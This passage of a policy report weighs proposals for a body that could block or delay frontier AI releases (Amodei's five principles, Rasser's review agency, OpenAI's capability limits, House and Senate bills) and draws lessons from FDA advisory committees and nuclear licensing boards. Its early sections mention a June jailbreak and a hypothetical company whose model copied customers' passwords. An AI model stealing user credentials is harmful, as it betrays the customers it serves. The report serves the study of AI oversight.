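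Amodei prefers a public regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic has also promoted the narrower draft bill, under which a federal judge decides. The bill covers dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Rasser, who writes on national security, proposes a new agency built around CAISI, with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding so that no administration can easily influence it.

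| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Timing | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with a majority of independent experts | Tests for cyber, biological and deception risks | Review up to 30 days before release | Government supervision of the body |
| Amodei's aviation-style regulator | The federal government | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders | Tests before release | A transparent process set out in law |
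| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | An evaluator's report, which the Commerce Department takes to court | Evaluator reports a grave danger within 72 hours | Appeal to a higher court |
| Rasser's review agency | The agency | Findings that someone independent has validated | 30 days before release; 72 hours in an emergency | Court review; orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines |

A judge would have been useful in June, because the government would have had to show its evidence and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of other models. But judges know little about AI and would depend on each side's experts. The bill's high threshold would also leave out serious but smaller dangers. Halden, the hypothetical company whose model copied customers' passwords, could release the model unless the likely damage came close to $1 billion.

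Rasser's plan deals most directly with what went wrong in June. The government would still bear the burden of proof, and the agency could order measures milder than a shutdown, such as a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. An emergency order would need a written decision within 30 days. Hassabis's body might have caught the jailbreak before the launch, but TechCentral notes that creating the body would not remove the export-control powers the government used in June. An administration could still ignore the body's verdict and send another letter.

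### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and other dangers to national security. The government could block a model that was too dangerous. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check that the rules were followed.

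The other two principles concern the speed of development. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The government could also block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without its protections improving to match.

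The waiting period would cover the internal use that most other reviews miss. It would apply even if no reviewer objected, giving evaluators time to find undetected dangers. But it would not specify what the developer must do if evaluators found something alarming on day 59, so Amodei's plan also needs the power to block. Anthropic's own trial, with a planned wait of only 14 days, is much weaker than the rule the company recommends.

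Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules.

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had caused it. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The postponement is a burden for a company that had listed its shares 11 days before, but no government ordered it and Anthropic can end it at any time.

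OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours. They proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, so the proposal does not yet give anyone the power to stop a model.

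The proposed measurement is also a problem. OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. A regulator using this measure alone might not know when a developer had reached a limit.

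### What Congress may do

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House, is being rewritten. Press accounts disagree on whether the original bill would let the government halt a model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, may go ahead with the new version without Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the original with her. The reported changes would require more disclosure of incidents, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict, but none of them would give the government power to stop a release.

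Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would not require a reviewer to weigh each model's benefits against its risks, but someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. To override a veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, including dozens from Republicans in the House and about 11 in the Senate.

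## What happened when FDA advisers and reviewers said no?

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress has given no agency this power over AI models. The FDA's own scientists review each application, and its officials approve or refuse it. Its advisory committees, which are panels of mostly outside experts, vote on questions the FDA puts to them, and the FDA may ignore the result. A staff reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market, but senior officials approved eteplirsen and aducanumab after the advisers had voted against both.

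### How a committee reaches a vote

The FDA appoints physicians, researchers, statisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives to its advisory committees for terms of up to four years, according to National Law Review's *FDA Launches Nationwide Recruitment Effort for Advisory Committees* (2026). People can nominate themselves, and consumer organisations help choose the consumer representatives. The agency can also add temporary voters for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that about half the voters in 88 meetings were temporary. Temporary appointments let the FDA bring in a specialist in a rare disease, but they also mean the agency picks many of the voters when it already knows which drug they will judge.

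Advisory committee members report their financial interests before a meeting, and the FDA excludes anyone with a serious conflict unless it grants a waiver. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members with financial ties only to the drug's maker tended to vote for the drug. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

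FDA staff first review the application and identify the questions they want outside help with, as McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* describes. The agency publishes briefing documents before the meeting, so the advisers and the public can read the staff's doubts. At the meeting, which is usually public, the company and the staff present their cases, and patients and other outsiders can speak. The committee then discusses the questions and votes.

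The wording of the question the FDA puts to its advisers matters. In 2019 the agency asked its cancer advisers whether it should delay a decision on selinexor, a blood cancer drug, until a larger trial had finished. They voted 8 to 5 to wait. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA approved the drug anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from the larger trial. One adviser objected that the agency should have waited until those data were public.

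### How often the FDA follows the vote

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA's decision differed from its advisers' recommendation in 22% of 376 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) covered 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the FDA's actions, 262 (88%) matched.

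The table separates the advisers' positive votes from their negative ones.

| Votes and date of comparison | Number of votes | Overall agreement | FDA followed a yes | FDA followed a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: all types of vote, about one year later | 376 | 78% | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, one year later | 215 | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, by November 2022 | 207 | 88% | 97% | 67% |

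A year after the vote, the FDA had followed positive and negative advice about equally often. By November 2022, however, it had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that advisers had voted against. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Many of the companies with negative votes may have used that time to gather better evidence, so not all 20 approvals were cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. But the agency usually did not ask the advisers about the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs in the whole period, and the committee changed from no to yes on six of them.

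When the FDA and its advisers disagreed between 2008 and 2015, the FDA was usually stricter. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) counts 62 stricter decisions and 21 more lenient ones. Almost half of the stricter decisions came in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than a tenth came in the last two years of the period, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. The totals for the whole period therefore overstate how strict the FDA was by 2015.

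The FDA was slowest to follow advice about products already on sale. Brennan reports that 27 of the meetings concerned safety actions, such as a new warning or a withdrawal, and that in 12 of them the agency did not act within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA followed safety votes much more often, in 23 of 26 cases, but they looked only at drugs and often allowed many more years for the agency to act. Both samples are small. Still, it is harder for a regulator to restrict a product that patients and doctors already use than to keep a new one from them.

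### Why agreement does not prove influence

FDA officials and advisers could agree on 88 of 100 drugs whether or not the advisers' vote influenced the officials. They might independently reach the same view of the evidence on all 88, or they might do so on 80 and the vote might change the officials' minds on the other 8.

Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the FDA, correctly guess its decision, or meet under conditions the agency has arranged to favour the outcome it wants. The FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee, writes the questions and supplies much of the evidence. Advisers may vote no because FDA staff have persuaded them that the drug should be refused.

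Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a divided vote than from a united one. A united committee may be harder to overrule. The evidence on some drugs may also be so clear that everyone reaches the same answer. A better measure of influence would compare the staff's position before the meeting with the vote and the final decision, because the clearest sign of influence is the agency changing its position after advisers disagree with it.

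### Thalidomide: holding out for evidence

A German company had sold the sedative thalidomide widely in Europe since about 1957. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. FDA supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy review, so they gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier.

At the time, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug. If it did nothing, even because someone forgot, the company could start selling. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day and that she understood one drug had been approved because the deadline was missed. A reviewer could prevent automatic approval by declaring the application incomplete, but had to specify what was missing. Kelsey did this repeatedly as Merrell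 sent more material.

Kelsey reviewed the human studies, while a chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the other parts of the application. A serious gap in any part was enough to hold the drug. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations, and the pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

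Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, said he had seen the letter at about the same time but had not mentioned it to her in several phone calls. He went to Europe to investigate and came back suggesting that poor diet might be to blame. Kelsey asked for proof and told Merrell to question the doctors who had given patients the drug for months. They found several more cases.

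Because a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, Kelsey and her colleagues wondered whether nine months of it might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and would not pay for a longer study, though it offered to put a warning on the label. The company wanted to start selling before Christmas, its best season for sedatives. Its staff visited and telephoned Kelsey constantly and complained to her superiors, who supported her, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history by a Washington public broadcaster.

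On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German company was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey was very surprised. She said her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds", because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. In Germany the drug had injured more than 2,500 babies.

Kelsey acted on a warning about nerve damage that Merrell had tried to explain away. The FDA did not yet know about the birth defects. She still protected the public from them because she noticed which studies were missing and could refuse a drug for lack of evidence, without having to prove that it was harmful.

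Kelsey could block only sales of thalidomide, which left a large gap. Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and told some of them they need not bother much with records. The FDA had thought only thirty or forty doctors were testing the drug. It later traced 17 affected births in the United States. Kelsey attributed ten to tablets from these trials and the others to thalidomide from abroad.

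Confusion over where people were taking thalidomide may also have delayed the discovery of its effects. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected the drug and asked American medical centres whether they had seen similar deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale all over the United States, so the small number of American cases seemed to show that the drug was not the cause.

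The scandal helped get the Kefauver-Harris Amendments through Congress in 1962. Companies now had to obtain patients' consent to trials and show that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to give the FDA their evidence before testing a drug on people, which brought trials like Merrell's under review. Congress also ended automatic approval, so companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

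### Eteplirsen: the staff lose an appeal

Eteplirsen treats some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle fibres intact. The drug's maker, Sarepta, based its application largely on data from 12 boys, which it compared with records of untreated patients.

In April 2016 dozens of patients and relatives urged the FDA's advisers to support Sarepta's drug eteplirsen. The committee voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to be reasonably likely to help patients. That was the test for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease while it runs further trials. Seven members also voted that the trial had not shown that the drug worked, while three voted that it had and three abstained.

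The FDA's reviewers also opposed approval. The agency then asked Sarepta for dystrophin measurements from another trial, which the committee had not seen. After 48 weeks, average dystrophin in that trial's patients had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought even this small increase was reasonably likely to help, and decided to approve the drug.

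Ellis Unger, a senior official under Woodcock, formally appealed, arguing that eteplirsen was probably ineffective and that approving it would give families false hope. Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, led the internal review of the dispute. She warned that approval could encourage other companies to apply before they had done the necessary research. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the FDA approved the drug in September.

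Nobody at the FDA showed that the warning that eteplirsen might not work was wrong. The advisers could only make recommendations, and Unger could appeal only to the commissioner, who chose to trust Woodcock. Woodcock had heard the objections in detail. She knowingly accepted a substantial risk that the drug was useless, because its known side effects were mild and the boys had few other options. That was a defensible way to weigh the risks, since refusing a drug that works would also have harmed patients. But her decision made the promised follow-up trial essential, and Sarepta missed its original deadline. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018.

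Because the vote was so close, 7 to 6, Woodcock could also easily answer anyone who accused her of ignoring the experts. Her own staff's objections were harder to dismiss because the staff had spent far longer studying the data than the advisers had. Their written appeal gave the public a detailed record of a disagreement that the advisory vote alone would not have revealed.

### Aducanumab: the advisers lose and the buyers refuse

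Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more data, Biogen concluded that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

FDA staff had worked closely with Biogen on the new analysis, and they jointly wrote the main briefing document for the advisers instead of the usual separate ones. The agency's neurology officials described the evidence favourably, but the advisers also had access to the view of an FDA statistician, who argued that the evidence did not show that the drug worked.

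In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

The FDA changed the basis for its decision and approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, on the theory that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. The approval did not formally contradict the advisory committee's answer, because the FDA had avoided asking the committee to vote on that theory. An FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid in that way.

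Three advisers resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He called the approval probably the worst in recent American history. The reaction was strong partly because such decisions were rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a count of six approvals after negative votes from 2017 to 2022.

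Hospitals and Medicare then limited the effects of the FDA's decision. Several large hospitals declined to give patients the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had halved its initial price of $56,000 a year, but few patients received the drug. In January 2024 the company announced it would abandon aducanumab and end the follow-up trial. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had not made the decision because of concerns about safety or effectiveness.

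Medicare and doctors therefore partly corrected the FDA's decision to approve the drug despite its advisers' warning that the evidence was too weak, but only after approval. Medicare did its own review of the evidence, so the advisers' vote may not have caused its decision, though the vote gave critics a clear public objection to cite. Meanwhile, patients had taken a drug that caused brain swelling or bleeding, often without symptoms, in about 40% of those on the high dose in the trials. The FDA's theory about amyloid later gained some support when lecanemab, a similar drug, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. The FDA asked its advisers about that trial in 2023, and they unanimously agreed that it confirmed a benefit.

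### Fewer meetings, and a restart in 2026

The FDA has been consulting its advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The investment bank Jefferies, using a narrower count, found seven in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency went against its advisers in three of the seven, approving two cancer drugs after negative votes and rejecting another product after a positive one. Jefferies found that the agency disagreed with its advisers 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024, but seven meetings are too few to establish a trend.

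George Tidmarsh, who then led the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he was considering ending advisory meetings about individual drugs. He called them redundant and a lot of work for both the company and the agency. He later seemed to retreat from this, and resigned in November. According to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, the FDA held no meeting on a drug application for nine months. The meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, when cancer advisers voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7 to 1 for a new use of another.

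More meetings followed that summer, after Commissioner Marty Makary had left. In June advisers unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July a panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or useful, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had made wider access to them part of his agenda.

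Advisers are sometimes less cautious than staff. At the end of July they voted 10 to 3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already rejected twice, although agency reviewers called its main trial "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* reports that the FDA's target date for a decision then passed without word. The day before the RP1 vote, the same committee had agreed with staff and voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne patients. The committee saw some promise in the therapy's results for arm function but thought they needed more study. The maker, Capricor, then added new data and shifted its application towards arm function. BioSpace's *Verdicts for Summit/Akeso, Capricor, Vertex mark FDA's stacked November* reports that these changes moved the decision date from August to 22 November.

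On 30 September the FDA began a national campaign to recruit advisory committee members, promising first consideration to voting candidates nominated by the end of November (Akin, *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees*, 2026). The new members will have influence only if the agency's leaders refer difficult drugs to them, and those leaders keep changing. Gardner reported on 1 December that the FDA was again getting a temporary head, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of Trump's term (*Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026).

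## Could nuclear safety advisers and licensing boards stop a reactor?

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board can refuse to license an American nuclear reactor, though the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can overrule it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can only give advice. In 1956 the committee doubted that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could yet be shown to be safe, but the government let its owners build it. In January 1984 a board refused a licence to the Byron plant in Illinois, then authorised one nine months later after more inspections.

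### From application to appeal

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a reactor can't go ahead if the regulator doesn't act. The NRC's engineers review the design, and the advisory committee reviews it separately. The commission appoints the committee's members, who are experts in fields such as reactor physics, materials and earthquakes. By law they must "advise the Commission with regard to the hazards" of reactors, as the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains. They write directly to the commissioners rather than through the agency's staff. The commissioners may disagree with a letter, but because the letters are public, everyone can see when they do.

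A contested hearing takes place only if somebody objects. The NRC announces the application and invites petitions from people who live nearby, groups with members there, and state, local or tribal governments. Petitioners must show that the licence could harm their own interests. They must also raise at least one specific objection, called a contention, and support it with facts or expert opinion. Boards reject many contentions. When the power company Exelon sought approval for a reactor site in Illinois, a board agreed to hear a coalition's argument about clean energy alternatives but not its arguments about radioactive waste, safety and security, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group in the coalition.

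A licensing board usually consists of one lawyer and two technical experts. It hears witnesses and rules on the contentions. The company has to prove its case, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. In 1984 an appeal board heard the case before the commissioners did, but the NRC has since abolished that step.

The law also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. The commissioners traditionally held these hearings at the end of the process to check their own staff's work, according to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

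In a contested hearing, the board relies heavily on the objectors to identify dangers. If they miss one, or cannot afford an expert to explain it, the board may never consider it.

### Fermi 1: build first, prove safety later

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more nuclear fuel than it used. A group of companies led by the utility Detroit Edison wanted to build it on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to judge the project's safety while also promoting nuclear power.

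Few people had run a breeder reactor like Fermi 1. In November 1955, part of the core of EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho, melted during a test, and engineers did not yet fully understand how its power behaved. The advisory committee had already asked for safeguards and more research at Fermi 1. On 6 June 1956, it wrote that there was too little information to give assurance that Fermi 1 could run at its site without danger to the public. It also doubted that experiments would provide the answers in time unless the government expanded them.

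The commission did not publish the letter. One of its members, Thomas Murray, disclosed the committee's doubts at a congressional hearing. Minutes of the commission's discussions, archived by the nonprofit ICAAD, record a request that Senator Clinton Anderson keep the report confidential and a complaint that Murray had released it improperly. In August 1956 the commission gave the company a provisional construction permit. It reasoned that the owners could build the reactor while research continued and prove it safe before running it.

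The commission had put off answering the warning and kept the right to refuse an operating licence later. But each month of construction made a refusal more expensive.

Several unions, including the car workers' union, challenged the permit. The commission held hearings and upheld its decision in 1959. A federal appeals court then set the permit aside, ruling that the commission needed to make the same safety findings before construction as before operation, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority accepted the two-step approach because the permit did not let the company operate the reactor until it had satisfied the commission about safety.

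Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once the owners had invested millions, the momentum would be on their side. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'," he wrote. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board faced similar pressure over the GPT-4 tests in India.

In 1957 Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards permanent by law, required it to review every power reactor and made its reports public. The committee still could not stop a project, but the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer keep the committee's objections secret.

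### Was it the accident the advisers had feared?

Before the reactor started, the advisory committee said in its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) that data gathered since 1956 had removed its reservations. By then, engineers had run fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union, as well as two more cores in EBR-I. They better understood how heat changed the reactor's power, how its core could bend out of shape, and how well the containment would hold. The committee supported running Fermi 1 at up to 1 megawatt of heat, compared with the planned 200. It said that instruments to detect radioactive material leaking from the fuel into the sodium could wait until the owners wanted higher power.

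On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power at Fermi 1, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms went off, the operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. Investigators needed more than a year to identify the metal. It had come from a plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel, which the designers had added late in the project as protection in case fuel melted. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

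The advisers had feared that fuel would melt, but probably not in this way. They worried mainly that the reactor's power might run out of control, or that melted fuel might collect and cause an explosion strong enough to break the containment. Neither happened. The list of problems that the committee considered settled in 1962 also does not include the blocked flow. The people who approved the reactor had not detected the danger from the loose plate, and the committee would have voted yes by the time the reactor started, so giving it a veto would not have prevented the accident.

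With a veto in 1956, the committee could have held up construction until the research was done, which might have taken about six years. The delay would have been expensive, and the owners might have given up, but the decision to start the reactor would have come before most of the money was spent. The research the committee wanted did take place, and the committee's letter may have helped bring that about. The evidence does not suggest that the commission pushed a reactor into service over the advisers' continuing objections.

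### Byron: a refusal over missing proof

Byron is a two-reactor plant about 17 miles southwest of Rockford, Illinois. Its owner, Commonwealth Edison, relied on its contractors to check much of the construction work, and they had to use qualified inspectors. In early 1982 an NRC team examined the site and found no serious construction defects, but it could not confirm from the contractors' records that their inspectors were competent. If they weren't, they might have missed defects in work the NRC team didn't check.

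Commonwealth Edison responded by having qualified inspectors recheck the first 90 days of work by a sample of the original inspectors. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95% of his measurements and other objective judgements, and at least 90% of his visual judgements of welds. If he failed, they checked his next 90 days too, and if he failed again, they checked all his remaining accessible work in that area.

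The Rockford League of Women Voters and two local alliances opposed the licence. The board decided in the company's favour on seven of eight disputed issues, according to an NRC (1984) filing in the case. The eighth was quality assurance, the system of checks meant to show that workers had built the plant properly. On 13 January 1984 the board refused the licence without waiting for the final results of the reinspection. It found that the company had not ensured that two contractors, Hatfield Electric and the piping firm Hunter, had used competent inspectors, but it did not find that the plant was dangerous.

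Like Frances Kelsey with thalidomide, the board could refuse because proof was missing, without first finding a bad weld.

The company appealed. In May the appeal board agreed that the plant should not get a license while these doubts remained, but said the licensing board should have waited for the reinspection results, which had arrived in February. It sent the case back for another hearing. The commissioners voted 5 to 0 not to intervene (Chilk, 1984, *ALAB-770*).

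### What the inspectors found

The appeal board's final decision, which an NRC lawyer attached to Fitzgerald (1985), *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, describes the results. Every sampled inspector from Hatfield, Hunter and a third firm, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, passed on objective judgements. Five failed on the welds they inspected in their first three months. Four had done no later inspections, so the reviewers checked other inspectors in their place, and all of those passed. The fifth, from Pittsburgh Testing, failed again. The reviewers then rechecked the rest of his accessible work and extended the programme to every other weld inspector at his firm whose work they could reach, all of whom passed.

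Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, evaluated the faults that the first inspectors had missed and concluded that none affected safety. The company repaired some and left others as they were. An expert for the objectors argued that an independent group should have done the evaluation, or that Sargent & Lundy should have set its criteria in advance. The concern was reasonable given the firm's role in the design, but the licensing board heard similar criticism from another witness and found the engineering sound.

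The second hearing also corrected a mistake in the refusal. Systems Control, a supplier whose quality checks had broken down, had sent Byron electrical equipment. In January the board believed that the company had reinspected all of it, but it then emerged that only a sample had been checked. NRC staff required a wider programme, and an outside engineering firm, Torrey Pines Technology, reviewed the supplier's work.

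The largest check covered the metal hangers that support electrical cable trays. Inspectors re-examined 30,767 of the 31,583 welded connections and found 83 with part of the weld missing, or about 1 in 370. None of these defects was serious enough to matter to the design.

On 16 October 1984 the licensing board reversed its decision and authorised the licences. The appeal board upheld this in December.

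The refusal therefore seems to have delayed Byron and strengthened the evidence that it was safe, without making it much safer. Commonwealth Edison had started the main reinspection before the board refused the licence, so the refusal did not cause it. The reopened case did lead to closer scrutiny of Systems Control's equipment, which could have exposed a dangerous fault but did not. The refusal may also have delayed the plant by less than the nine months between the two decisions, because the company might not have been ready to start it in January.

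The objectors deserve part of the credit. In an NRC hearing transcript, the League of Women Voters said that its lawyer, Jane Whicher, had raised deficiencies that "would not have been litigated otherwise". The NRC's own inspectors had found the problem with the records first, but she made the company answer for it before judges who could refuse the license.

### How often boards refuse

Byron appears to be the only nearly finished commercial power plant that a licensing board has refused to license on safety grounds, and that refusal lasted nine months. No official count of the boards' refusals seems to exist. Boards have also turned down applications for other reasons. In 2012 one ruled that a French-owned company could not hold a licence for a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, because the law forbids foreign control.

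Defenders of the system argue that companies change or abandon bad projects before a board has to refuse them, and there are good examples. In 1964 the California utility PG&E gave up a reactor at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, days after the Atomic Energy Commission's staff called the site unsuitable. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality assurance failures. In January 1984, the same month as the Byron refusal, Zimmer's owners announced that they would convert the nearly complete plant to coal.

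In both cases, though, the pressure came from the agency's staff or commissioners, not a board. At Bodega Bay the advisory committee had been willing to let the project go ahead. The staff can also refuse an application, as they did in 2022 when the start-up Oklo had not supplied enough information about its small reactor.

Most abandoned reactor projects are weak evidence of whether regulators could stop a reactor. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Safety rules added to the cost of some of those plants, but utilities would have cancelled many under any regulator. As with the drugs that companies never submit to the FDA, the number of cancelled reactors does not show how many the regulator stopped.

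The boards may have had more influence through how companies prepared for hearings. An owner that expects hostile lawyers to question its welding records has a reason to keep better ones. At Byron, though, the prospect of a hearing was not enough to make the contractors keep good records.

### Shorter deadlines since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the new rules should balance safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. The agency must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) contrasts the 18 months with a 25-month deadline that Congress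 set in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

The order enforces its deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can collect from applicants, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The agency therefore loses money when a review is late, but the reactor does not get a license by default. This is much safer than the automatic approval the FDA once had, because reviewers can still refuse an application that lacks evidence, if they are willing to do so on time.

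The NRC has since changed how both review bodies work. The table draws on National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) and two articles from The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) and *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a contested hearing | After the staff's technical review | As soon as practicable once a board accepts an objection |
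| Length of a contested hearing | Often years | About 11 to 13.5 months in most cases, under six in the simplest |
| Size of the advisory committee | No more than 15 members, no minimum | No more than 15, at least seven |
| Applications to extend a reactor's licence | The commission had to send them to the committee | The commission can choose to |
| The NRC's safety research | The committee reviewed it every three years | The committee reviews it only if the commission asks |

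The new hearing rules apply to cases that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. The new rules for the committee take effect on 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

### What the changes may cost

Faster hearings help everyone if they settle the same questions sooner. Long cases cost both objectors and companies money. The NRC estimated in March that the proposed version of its rule would save participants and the agency $51.7 million over five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). Independent judges will still preside. The agency also dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make objectors argue the merits of their case before a board had agreed to hear it.

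The timing is more worrying. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that a contested hearing will end no later than the staff's technical review, so objectors may have to make their case before they can read the staff's finished analysis. After a set completion date, a new objection must also meet the stricter test for reopening a closed case. At Byron, the crucial reinspection results arrived a month after the board's decision, and the news about Systems Control's equipment came even later. The appeal board chose to wait for the evidence and hold another hearing, which will be harder for a board working to a fixed date.

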